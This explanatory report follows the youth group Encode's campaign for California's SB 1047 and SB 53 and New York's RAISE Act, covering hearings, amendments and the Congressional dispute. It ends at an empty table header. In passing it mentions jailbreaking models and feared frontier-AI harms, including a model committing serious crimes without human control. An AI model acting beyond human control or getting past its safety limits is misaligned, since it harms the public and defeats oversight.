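# Youth advocacy groups and the frontier AI bills of California and New York

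## What is Encode, and what does sponsoring a bill involve?

Encode is an American advocacy group that campaigns for laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Sneha Revanur, a native of San José, California, founded it as Encode Justice in 2020, when she was 15. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, described it as a youth-led group that pushes policymakers and AI companies to put people at the centre of the technology. Encode and other young activists later campaigned for three state bills on the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the third, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025, on condition that legislators rewrite it.

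The group shortened its name between the two California campaigns. It appears as Encode Justice in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis of SB 1047 for a hearing that April, and as Encode in the California Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a staff analysis of SB 53 from that September.

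These analyses give only a sponsor's name, so neither one shows how many people worked for Encode in either year or what legal form it had. By August 2024, when Revanur was about 19, the group had a vice president of political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, who spoke for it in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release on SB 1047 from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Encode had officers and at least one post for political work, so it was more formally organized than a school club, but a job title is weak evidence of the size of its staff.

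### The work of a sponsor in California

In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the member who introduces it. Californians call that member the author, and members of either house who add their names are coauthors. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines "sponsor" more broadly, to include any "private individual, or group who develops a measure and advocates its passage". A youth group can therefore sponsor a bill, as a union or trade association can, but it cannot introduce the bill or vote on it.

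LeBov and Micheli (2023), in *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature*, a guide for lobbyists, warn that a sponsor in effect becomes an extension of the legislator's office. The work starts before any bill exists. The sponsor researches the problem, finds out why earlier attempts failed, drafts language and a fact sheet, and sounds out likely opponents, committee staff, the Department of Finance and the governor's office. Then it has to find a legislator to author the bill. LeBov and Micheli call this one of the most complex choices in the process and advise having substitutes in mind, since the first choice often falls through. Micheli (2024), in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*, notes that whoever writes the first draft, the Legislature's own lawyers in the Office of Legislative Counsel draft the text that members vote on.

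Once the author has introduced the bill, the sponsor builds a coalition, organises letters, calls and office visits, negotiates amendments with opponents, and lobbies committee members and their staff from both parties. It picks the witnesses for each hearing and prepares their roughly two minutes of testimony. If the bill passes committee, the sponsor lobbies the full chamber, seeks press coverage where it would help, and talks to the governor's staff, as it should have been doing throughout. After a veto, it decides whether to try again with a changed text. LeBov and Micheli note that major or controversial bills often take several years. The path from SB 1047 to SB 53 is an example.

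LeBov and Micheli write that most committee members have made up their minds before a hearing, and that testimony may turn a vote or two but most hearings are "for show". Both know the trade, but this is their general judgement and they did not measure it. It is still relevant to the young advocates, because testimony was the part of their work that the public could watch most easily.

The title of sponsor also doesn't show who did what. Micheli rejects critics' complaint that sponsors make all the decisions while legislators barely understand their own bills. Even on a sponsored bill, Micheli writes, the legislator's staff prepare the committee's background material, write talking points, recruit supporters, answer opponents and deal with reporters. Sponsors do much of the same work, and three organisations shared the role on SB 1047 and SB 53. Crediting Encode with a particular letter,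 clause or vote therefore requires evidence beyond its status as a co-sponsor.

In California's 2013–2014 session, 67% of bills with a listed sponsor became law, compared with 43% of all bills, according to KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law*. These figures are more than ten years old, and it is unclear how much of the difference comes from sponsors' work, since an organisation with limited time will prefer to back bills that can pass.

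Legislators and the public usually learn who is sponsoring a bill from the author's fact sheet or the committee analysis. The Judiciary Committee's staff listed the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as co-sponsors of SB 1047. The first page of the SB 53 floor analysis lists that bill's sponsors, Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, beside the word "SOURCE". The three also head its support list, marked "co-source", above 45 other organisations. Two of those 45, the Center for Youth and AI and the Youth Leadership Institute, have "youth" in their names, but they supported the bill without sponsoring it. Encode and Economic Security California Action were the only groups to sponsor both bills.

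### Why the RAISE Act had no outside sponsors

New York follows the congressional usage. Under the New York State Senate's *Rules of the Senate of the State of New York* (2025), a bill can come from a senator, a committee, the Assembly, an order of the Senate or, for budget matters, the governor, but not from an outside organisation. It must carry its sponsor's name, and other senators may join as multi-sponsors. The introducer keeps exclusive control of the bill until the Senate formally acts on it.

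The RAISE Act's sponsors are therefore all legislators, and Encode could only be a supporter. The printed bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), names Senator Andrew Gounardes and twelve colleagues. The New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* lists Assemblymember Alex Bores as sponsor, with 17 co-sponsors.

A New York bill's supporters can still appear in its bill jacket. The New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process* explains that the state keeps this file when a governor signs or vetoes a bill, and that it holds the memos, letters and comments that agencies, organisations and individuals sent to the governor's office. A letter in the jacket is New York's closest equivalent to a place on California's "SOURCE" line, but it means much less, since opponents' letters go into the same file.

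### What the three bills contained

All three bills concern frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models. The drafters needed a definition that a court could apply, and they relied mainly on computing power. Each bill sets the threshold at 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations in training, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The March 2024 text of SB 1047 also covered any model that would probably perform as well on common benchmarks. By that August, Wiener's office was describing the bill as covering systems that cost more than $100 million to train.

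New York's legislators combined the two tests in June 2025, so a model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. They also covered smaller models made by distillation (training on a larger model or its output) if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Without this clause, a company could escape the law by shrinking a covered model. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold and divided developers by annual revenue. Those with more than $500 million have the full set of duties, while the rest publish a shorter report.

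The harms the bills aim to prevent are called "critical harm" in SB 1047 and the first RAISE text, and "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Both terms refer to mass casualties or very large losses, for instance from a biological weapon built with a model's help, or from a model that commits serious crimes with no human in control. A safety framework (called a safety and security protocol in some of the texts) is the developer's written plan for testing its models for such risks and reducing them. CalCompute, which Wiener put into both of his bills, is a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups that cannot afford their own.

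| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (text of September 2025) | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Wiener (author); Roth, Rubio, Stern (coauthors) | Wiener (author) and others | Gounardes and Bores (sponsors), with co-sponsors | Gounardes (sponsor of the Senate's amending bill) |
| Outside sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode | Economic Security California Action, Encode, Secure AI Project | None; the rules allow only legislators | None; the rules allow only legislators |
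| Who is covered | March 2024: models above 10^26 operations or of similar ability. August 2024: training cost above $100 million | Models above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $100 million in total computing costs for frontier models | Same lines as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Safety protocol before training; means of shutdown; outside audits; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety protocol; keep test records; no release at unreasonable risk; report incidents within 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours; file ownership details with a new state office |
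| Harm threshold | March 2024: mass casualties from weapons, or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, in staff's summary | 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Maximum penalty | March 2024: 10% of the model's development cost without labour, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
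| Key votes | Senate 32–1; Assembly 48–16; Senate on the final text 30–9 | Senate 37–0; Assembly 45–7 | Both houses passed it on June 12, 2025 | Assembly passed it on March 11, 2026 |
| Outcome | Newsom vetoed it, September 29, 2024 | Newsom signed it, September 2025 | Hochul signed it, December 19, 2025 | Hochul signed it, March 27, 2026 |
| In force | Never | January 1, 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

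The thresholds and penalties dated March 2024 come from an early version of SB 1047, which changed repeatedly in the Legislature before Newsom vetoed it. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists the bill's Assembly vote as 48–16, while Wiener's office announced 49–15 on the day of the vote. Senate staff recorded SB 53's 45–7 Assembly vote before a roll call was available, and the Senate still had to accept the Assembly's changes. SB 53's effective date is based on the general rule in CALBO's *Overview of Legislative Process* that most California bills take effect on the first of January after they become law. Urgency bills are an exception, but SB 53 was not one, since it needed only 21 votes in the Senate and urgency bills need 27.

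SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and the first RAISE text contained a similar ban. SB 53 has no such ban, but it requires a company to publish a safety framework and follow it, and penalizes a company that breaks its framework or misleads the public. Staff described SB 53 as a narrower approach focused on transparency, which drew on the expert group Newsom convened after his veto.

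New York reached a similar result through a chapter amendment. The governor negotiates changes with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor, signs the original bill, and relies on them to pass the changes later as a separate bill. No law requires them to do so, but legislatures have so far kept these agreements. Hochul uses chapter amendments on roughly one bill in seven, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

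Hochul's stated reason was that the June text imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to her signing memorandum as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole article that the RAISE Act had created and replaced it with a new one. The new article took much of its language from California and dropped the ban on risky releases. On paper, the first version was briefly in force, because the ninetieth day after Hochul's first signature fell on March 19, 2026, eight days before she signed the replacement.

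Some of the changes went against developers. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to just over 50, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can now write further rules. The bill also kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes and Bores presented the $3 million fine for repeat violations as an increase over California's, but it was a tenth of the fine their own bill had set in June.

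The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), pointed to a remaining tension with the Trump administration, which wants one federal AI law instead of separate state laws. Such a law could preempt, or override, state laws.

The procedure also gave Gounardes and Bores, as the bill's sponsors, a recognised place in the talks with Hochul over the final text. Encode and the other youth groups, as supporters, could write to the governor and campaign in public, but had no right to join the talks.

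## What did Encode tell the committees about SB 1047?

As a sponsor of SB 1047, Encode supplied one of the bill's two main supporting witnesses at each of three committee hearings in 2024. Revanur testified on April 2 and June 18, and Sunny Gandhi on July 2. The nonprofit news organisation CalMatters publishes transcripts of all three hearings. They contain small errors (one spells Revanur's name "Ravenur"), so some quoted words may be wrong.

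The hearings left little time for argument. In CalMatters' transcript of the April 2 hearing, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), the chair, Senator Thomas Umberg, gives each side two main witnesses with two minutes apiece. Everyone else could state only their name, affiliation and position. Some people had asked Umberg to allow more testimony on SB 1047, which he ranked among the most important bills of the year, but he kept to the usual rule. The two Assembly committees followed much the same rule. Main witnesses spoke again only if a legislator called on them, and no member asked Revanur a question at either of her hearings.

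| | April 2, Senate Judiciary | June 18, Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | July 2, Assembly Judiciary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode's witness | Sneha Revanur | Sneha Revanur | Sunny Gandhi |
| Other main supporter | Nathan Calvin, Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Ari Kagan, Economic Security California Action | Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety |
| Main opponents | Ronak Daylami, California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber); Jess Meyers, Chamber of Progress | A speaker from a San Diego weather-forecasting company; Ronak Daylami, CalChamber | Laura Bennett, CalChamber; Ion Stoica, University of California, Berkeley |
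| Technical expert on hand | Chris Painter, METR (did not speak) | Chris Painter, METR (answered one question) | Chris Painter, METR (did not speak) |

### Revanur's two statements

Revanur's April and June statements each run to about 300 words, and more than half of the second repeats the first almost word for word. She began both by giving her age, 19, and calling Encode a "global youth movement for safe, equitable AI". She said she had founded it as a teenager in San José and that it had since spread far beyond California, though the state, home to the largest technology companies, remained central to its work. She ended both by saying that a handful of AI companies were shaping her generation's future without its knowledge or consent. Because Congress had stalled, she said, responsibility for overseeing AI fell on California.

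Revanur claimed no technical expertise, and her standing came from her age and the group she led. Her age gave her no special stake in preventing a pandemic or a power grid failure, since either would hurt people of every age. She could argue more forcefully that young people would live longest with the companies' decisions and had no part in making them.

In the middle of her April statement, Revanur spoke about harm to young people. She said society had failed to control social media, and that she had seen her peers become addicted to screens and "be nudged to suicide". She then turned to OpenAI's new products Sora, which generates realistic video from a short written prompt, and Voice Engine, announced only days before, which imitates a person's voice from a short recording. She said she was scared that the risk of severe harm was growing along with the models' abilities. She also presented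 CalCompute, the public computing cluster, as a measure for young people, since it would give "young innovators" a chance to compete.

In June she did not mention social media, Sora or Voice Engine. She said in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) that trust in the largest AI companies was crumbling and that they were racing to release more powerful models "without regard for the large-scale risks". She said history showed that nobody should blindly trust industry to regulate itself, especially when doing so cut into profits. She accused the big companies of fearmongering about the bill and pointed out that they had already voluntarily made similar commitments, which she said the state should now write into law. She added that SB 1047 would "clarify the duty of care for developers", building on existing law. This time she described CalCompute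 as a way to open up innovation in general. She now described the people bearing the risks as "consumers and the public", and mentioned young people only as those who would inherit the results.

### Why the change of argument mattered

SB 1047 applied to mass casualties and damage on the scale of hundreds of millions of dollars. An addictive app, a faked video or a cloned voice would rarely cause harm that large, so most of what Revanur described in April fell outside the bill. No opponent told the April committee that her examples were good reasons for some other law. In July, Wiener told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that other bills before the Legislature dealt with deepfakes (faked images, video and audio).

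Her April argument works better as a precedent. Legislators had waited to act on social media until the harm was widespread, and they could avoid the same mistake with AI. Wiener used the comparison this way in June, when a member asked him what harm waiting would do. It is a general reason to act early, but it is not evidence that a frontier model could cause a catastrophe or that the tests in SB 1047 would catch such a model.

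The June argument fitted the bill much more closely. SB 1047 would have required companies to test their largest models for severe risks and let the state's Attorney General sue those that did not. The bill would add little if the companies would reliably do this testing anyway, so distrust of them is a direct argument for its main requirement. Revanur could make that argument without showing that a catastrophe was likely.

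The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for that day's hearing, opened with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies. The employees warned of risks ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control over AI that could end in human extinction. Revanur did not mention the letter, but committee members who had read the analysis would already have seen these warnings from people who had worked in the industry.

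The opposition had also grown by June. In April, Umberg said he had received only two letters against the bill, although there had been many phone calls. Three people came to the microphone to oppose it that day, and ten did in June. This may be why Revanur spent part of her testimony on the companies' lobbying, though neither transcript gives her reasons for rewriting the statement.

Two points in the June version were open to challenge. Revanur said that companies released models without regard for large risks, but also that they had made commitments much like the bill's requirements. Both can be true only if the commitments meant little in practice, and she gave no example of a company breaking one. The commitments did count against the claim that safety testing was impossible, but they did not address the concern of companies that were willing to test and feared being sued over the results.

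Her remark about the duty of care touched on the same fear. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. It comes from tort law, under which injured people can sue for compensation. Wiener told the June committee that anyone harmed by an AI model could already bring such a suit, and he confirmed that SB 1047 would not change that. Under the bill, he said, only the Attorney General could sue, and only after a catastrophe that followed a failure to test. "Clarify" was therefore a fair word, because the bill spelled out one thing a careful developer must do, but a developer could still reasonably see it as one more way to be sued.

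### The witnesses beside her

Revanur spoke of "severe harm" in April and "large-scale risks" in June, but named no mass-casualty scenario in either statement. She left the details to the supporters who sat next to her.

Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research organisation. In April he told the senators that AI systems which had struggled to count to ten four years earlier could now write software and steer robots. He said the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI had warned that the next generation of models could help people attack critical infrastructure or develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. He also named the eminent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as supporters of the bill. Umberg cut him off when he ran over his two minutes. The committee heard most of the case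 for fearing a catastrophe from Calvin and Wiener, and heard from Revanur what was at stake for young people.

Ari Kagan's testimony in June overlapped more with Revanur's. He represented Economic Security California Action and had also founded an AI startup that made donation software for nonprofits, which was useful against the charge that the bill would crush small firms. He warned of a model that could knock out California's electric grid or help cause another pandemic. Current models did not pose these risks, he said, but the next generation might. Like Revanur, he argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, but he was more specific. He said Google, Meta and OpenAI had made theirs in Seoul a month earlier, and a company that kept its promises could fall behind rivals that did not. Revanur's argument relied more on the companies' bad faith than Kagan's, which could support a law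 even if every company meant well.

Wiener also brought Chris Painter to the hearings to answer technical questions. Painter was policy director of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities. He told the June committee that METR took no position on legislation. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what the testing involved and how long it took. Painter's impression was that, for the models then available, it took fewer than ten weeks and cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testing would cost a single-digit percentage of that.

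Painter's was the only estimate of testing costs at either of Revanur's hearings. He added that companies tested in many different ways and that their costs would vary. His figure left out legal advice and the risk of being sued, which was the opponents' main complaint.

### The opponents' case

Ronak Daylami of CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, testified at both hearings. In April she said that her members shared the goal of safe AI but could not work with the bill's terms. She objected to the "positive safety determination", a developer's formal finding that a model was safe, which the bill required before training began. She also objected that developers would be liable even when somebody else had jailbroken a model, meaning tricked it into ignoring its safety limits. She argued that these burdens would make companies hold back on AI tools that might protect Californians from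 dangerous models built elsewhere. CalChamber (2024) repeated the complaint about infeasible requirements in its report of the hearing and added that the federal government was the right body to deal with AI safety.

By June, committee amendments had simplified the requirements, and Daylami acknowledged that these were the largest changes to the bill so far. She still objected to the threshold for covered models, the liability provisions and the requirement that a developer be able to shut a model down completely. She said the shutdown requirement made no exception for harmless uses of the model.

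Jess Meyers (the transcript's spelling) spoke in April for Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. She argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the building of models. She said a developer could not certify a model as safe before training it, because nobody would yet know what it could do. She also said the bill favoured established companies, because it exempted "derivative" models, which are adapted from existing ones, while newcomers that trained their own models from scratch would face the full requirements. She added that computing power was getting cheaper, so the 10^26 threshold might catch much smaller firms within a few years.

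Wiener replied that the group's members included Google, Meta and Amazon, and that it was odd for big companies to complain about a law that favoured them. But the group's membership had no bearing on her point about cheaper computing. Umberg called the concern legitimate and asked her to send wording to fix it. By June, Wiener was stressing that the bill covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, a figure that would rise with inflation.

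The first opposing witness in June came from a San Diego company that forecast the weather for farmers and landowners. The speaker admitted that the bill would not cover the company's present model, but feared that restrictions on large models would "trickle down" to the small firms that built on them. The speaker also worried that an arsonist could use a forecast meant to help farmers save water to pick the driest day, and that the company might be liable for the fire. By Wiener's account of the bill, it would not be, because its model was too small and the bill would protect a developer that had done its safety testing. It was harder to dismiss the broader worry that a small firm could lose a large model it depended on.

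None of these witnesses responded to Revanur or mentioned her, her age, her generation or social media. This was partly because witnesses arrived with two-minute speeches and had no time set aside for rebuttal. Their objections were also mostly about drafting and liability, which she had said little about.

Daylami came closest in June, when the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked why companies that would have to obey the European Union's stricter AI law objected to this one. Daylami replied in part that people kept complaining about Congress, but that "the Federal Government is acting in the space". Wiener and Revanur had both made that complaint. When Bauer-Kahan asked which federal measures anyone could enforce, Daylami named none. She said CalChamber wanted to see what Washington did before deciding whether California needed to add to it.

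### The hearings of April 23 and July 2

CalMatters' *SB 1047* lists a hearing of about 20 minutes before the Senate Governmental Organization Committee on April 23. Revanur does not seem to have testified there, as her CalMatters profile, *Sneha Revanur*, lists appearances only on April 2 and June 18. The profile does not cover her colleagues, so someone else from Encode may have spoken.

Encode testified on July 2. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), Gandhi described the group as the leading global youth movement for safe AI, with more than 1,000 members "across every inhabited continent". He said it had advised bodies from the White House to the European Union. Nobody at the hearing questioned these claims. At each of the three hearings, one witness spoke for Encode and no other member gave a name in support.

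Gandhi did not give his age. Unlike Revanur, he set out what the bill required: developers would test their models for catastrophic hazards, adopt safety practices and report to the government. He also talked about social media, as she had in April, but made a sharper point. Ten years earlier, he said, nobody had asked Facebook whether it had tried to work out its algorithms' effects on society or to reduce the harm. The main requirement of SB 1047 would make AI developers answer much the same question. He also told the committee that Encode's people had been threatened and its credibility attacked because of its campaign for the bill, but he did not name anyone responsible.

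Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, sat beside him. Hendrycks had helped to create a widely used component of AI models and a test of whether they hold knowledge useful for making weapons of mass destruction. He later gave examples, which Revanur's argument from distrust had lacked. He said that Meta and Microsoft had disbanded teams working on responsible AI and that many safety staff had left OpenAI. These were signs of weakening commitment, but they did not prove that any company had broken a specific promise.

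Laura Bennett, speaking for CalChamber, compared the bill to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around the engine. Eleven people had added their names in opposition before Wiener replied, including Chris Micheli, co-author of the lobbyists' guide to sponsored bills, who spoke for the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce. Wiener denied that the bill required any guarantee, and said that existing law already made vehicle manufacturers reduce the risk of misuse.

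Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of four companies, predicted that the bill would drive researchers abroad and leave Americans using Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. He also gave the only real reply to the argument about voluntary commitments, when Assemblymember Damon Connolly asked the opponents whether the public should rely on such promises where catastrophic harm was possible. Stoica called the risks and the tests hypothetical. He wanted the state to pay for research into how models work and for public benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone could run. He said companies would then compete to do well on the benchmarks, and legislators could make testing compulsory later if some refused.

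Under his plan, no law would apply until good benchmarks existed. Until then, the public would depend on the companies' own testing, the arrangement Revanur had asked the June committee to end. Connolly had also asked whether the opponents had signed the voluntary commitments themselves, and neither witness told him.

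## What else did Encode do for SB 1047 before the veto?

Encode did the rest of its work on SB 1047 alongside the bill's two other sponsors. Much of it was writing for the public: an open letter to members of Congress, an opinion piece, press statements and appeals for people to call the governor.

### How the three sponsors shared the work

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supplied most of the technical argument. Its witnesses had given the committees the detailed case for fearing a catastrophe, and it seems to have coordinated the campaign's experts. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the three sponsors' joint press release, gave reporters an address at the Center for interviews with former OpenAI employees, actors, and academics such as Yoshua Bengio. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blogger who backed the bill guessed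 that the Center had provided "much-needed technical expertise".

Economic Security California Action concentrated on corporate power. In Senator Scott Wiener's press release on the Assembly vote, its director, Teri Olle, said Californians should hold large technology companies accountable for "their outsized influence and unchecked power". Encode brought in young people and spoke for them. The groups shared the press work, each with its own press contact and its own quotation in the veto release.

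It is harder to tell who lobbied legislators in private. According to *Tech bros hate this college student*, a September 2025 Los Angeles Times column, Encode hired the lobbyist Lea-Ann Tratten in 2024. At the June 2024 hearing, however, Tratten appeared for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. She may have had both clients at once, since lobbyists often have several, or Encode may have hired her later in the year. The column and the hearing transcript don't show which group was paying her in June. California requires groups that employ lobbyists to report what they pay them, and those filings would be better evidence.

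### The House Democrats' objections

In August 2024, some members of Wiener's own party opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, who represents Revanur's home town of San José, wrote to Wiener on August 7. On August 15, she and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) lists the others as Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

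Lofgren's main argument, in a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), was that no standardised test could yet show with confidence whether a model could cause a "critical harm". She thought it premature to make companies liable without such tests. She also objected that the bill addressed hypothetical dangers while largely ignoring visible ones, such as misinformation, discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes.

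Lofgren also argued that if the original developer remained liable for what other people did with a model, developers would stop releasing models openly, and the small companies that depended on open models would suffer. A month earlier, the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration had advised against restricting such models for the time being. She also feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold products from California, as Meta had recently done with some advanced models in Europe.

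On the day the eight Democrats wrote to Newsom, Wiener accepted amendments, several of which the AI company Anthropic had suggested. He gave up a planned state agency, removed the threat of perjury charges and narrowed the Attorney General's power to sue before harm occurred, according to a San Francisco Chronicle article that Government Technology republished as *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

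In an August 19 letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still opposed the bill. They argued that it would do little to stop someone from building a weapon, because a developer in another state could release an open model that would reach Californians over the internet. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools and materials that weapons require. They supported the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, although they found CalCompute's funding unclear.

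### Gandhi's reply

The following week, Gandhi answered the eight signers and Pelosi in *Setting the Record Straight*, an open letter on the campaign's website. He wrote that it was surprising to see members of a gridlocked Congress obstruct a state that was taking action, and that they could pass a national rule overriding California's if they wanted one. Congress still had no comprehensive law on data privacy, social media harms or net neutrality, and he counted the TikTok ban as the only exception to this inaction.

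Lofgren and Eshoo pointed out that they had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which led to a federal framework for managing AI risks, and that the Science Committee had held fifteen hearings on those risks since 2019. They had also defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption. They argued that AI was different because Washington would have to negotiate international rules and protect the country's lead over China. These are serious reasons to prefer a federal law, but, as Gandhi complained, none of the work they listed had placed a binding safety duty on a developer.

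Later events mostly proved him right. After the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation pressed California's members of Congress to lead on AI and reminded them that they had endorsed whistleblower protections (*ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). A year later, the Los Angeles Times columnist wrote that Congress had shown "approximately zero interest" in taking on AI.

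Gandhi then repeated the comparison with social media that he and Revanur had made in committee. He wrote that young activists had warned about the technology industry for years, and that their generation had lived with the resulting misinformation, worse mental health and damage to democracy. The comparison had more force in this letter than at the hearings because he was writing to members of the body that had failed to act. But Lofgren could accept the comparison and still think that SB 1047 required tests that nobody knew how to run.

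On testing, Gandhi replied that the bill required only "reasonable care" and that leading companies had already promised the White House much the same thing. Courts apply that standard to new technologies without waiting for perfect knowledge, so the law could work without agreed tests. It would be less predictable, though, because neither a company nor a judge could be sure in advance how much testing was enough.

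Gandhi's argument was weaker when he said that the Democrats were simply wrong about guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. Lofgren had overlooked a NIST draft when she wrote that the bill made firms adhere to NIST guidance that did not yet exist. Gandhi answered that the bill contained no such requirement and that NIST had published guidance in July, but he presented the draft as finished. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, had already told Lofgren on August 11 that NIST had issued a detailed draft but not yet the final version.

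Gandhi made two points about open-source models. The first was that developers had to be able to shut a model down only while they still controlled it, so a company would not need a switch for copies that strangers had downloaded. Wiener had told Lofgren the same, and she and Eshoo did not repeat the objection in the body of their letter to Rivas. Gandhi also wrote that anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting an open model would take over responsibility for its safety. This did not cover the case that troubled the bill's critics most, in which someone spent less than that and the original developer still had to answer for having taken reasonable care. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that this would make developers responsible for "the whole chain of innovation".

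Gandhi had a better answer to the fear that companies would leave, arguing that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so moving its headquarters would not exempt it, and that few companies would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over the cost of safety tests. Lofgren's example of Meta in Europe showed that a company might withhold one product while staying in a market. But by Wiener's and Gandhi's account of the bill, a company that withheld a model from California would still have the same duties if it did any other business there, so it would have little reason to withhold the model.

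The two sides came closest to agreeing on present and future harms. Gandhi agreed that SB 1047 did nothing about deepfakes or misinformation and said that legislators should deal with both kinds of harm. He wrote that Encode was working on pornographic deepfakes, civil liberties and the use of AI in war. Revanur had similarly told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in late 2023, before Wiener introduced the bill, that Encode was shifting towards catastrophic threats without losing sight of existing ones.

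California's Legislature was taking the same approach. In his reply to Lofgren, Wiener listed nine other AI bills on subjects from election deepfakes to automated decisions, and Newsom signed 17 AI measures that year. The charge of ignoring present harms fairly described SB 1047 but not the state's legislation as a whole.

Lofgren had also written that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. Gandhi responded that AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons and that researchers had turned GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the previous year, into a rudimentary tool for hacking websites. These examples of what models could do cannot refute her statement about harm, and Gandhi did not claim that anyone had died as a result. But a law meant to prevent a first catastrophe has to rely on such evidence. Lofgren and Gandhi disagreed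 over how much of it a legislature needs before it acts.

Gandhi also accused the Democrats of repeating the industry's talking points and spreading misinformation. Some of the bill's opponents had misdescribed it. The startup investor Y Combinator had suggested that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that a perjury conviction would have required a statement the developer knew to be false. Lofgren did not make the claim about jail in her letters to Wiener and Rivas.

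A Guardian column that Encode reposted on its *In the News* page reported that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together taken more than $4 million in industry contributions. The money may explain why the three listened to the companies, but it does not show whether safety testing was mature enough to put into law.

Several of Gandhi's replies closely follow Wiener's August 11 letter, including the list of laws Congress had failed to pass, the TikTok exception and the remark about the fifth-largest economy. Encode added the voice of a generation that would "inherit the consequences", an appeal to public opinion and a much sharper tone. Gandhi asked the Democrats to withdraw their opposition if the Assembly passed the bill. The Assembly passed it, but Pelosi was still objecting as it went to Newsom, KQED reported. Lofgren later praised the veto.

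### The 77% poll

Gandhi told the House Democrats that 77% of likely California voters supported SB 1047 and that their opposition was therefore out of step with their constituents. According to Wikipedia's article on the bill, the figure came from a poll by the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind one of the bill's sponsors, in which 77% of Californians supported a proposal to require companies to test AI models for safety risks. Testing was the bill's central idea, but a voter could approve of it and still dislike the liability or shutdown provisions. The poll was also statewide, so it did not measure opinion in those members' districts.

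The Guardian columnist, who supported the bill, counted six statewide polls that gave voters arguments for and against it, and all six found strong majorities in favour. The columnist acknowledged that groups sympathetic to SB 1047 had commissioned or conducted the polls, which is why opponents dismissed them as biased. In September, a sympathetic pollster worked with an opponent to test the arguments against the bill and found lower support.

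| Result | Respondents | What they supported | Who was behind the poll |
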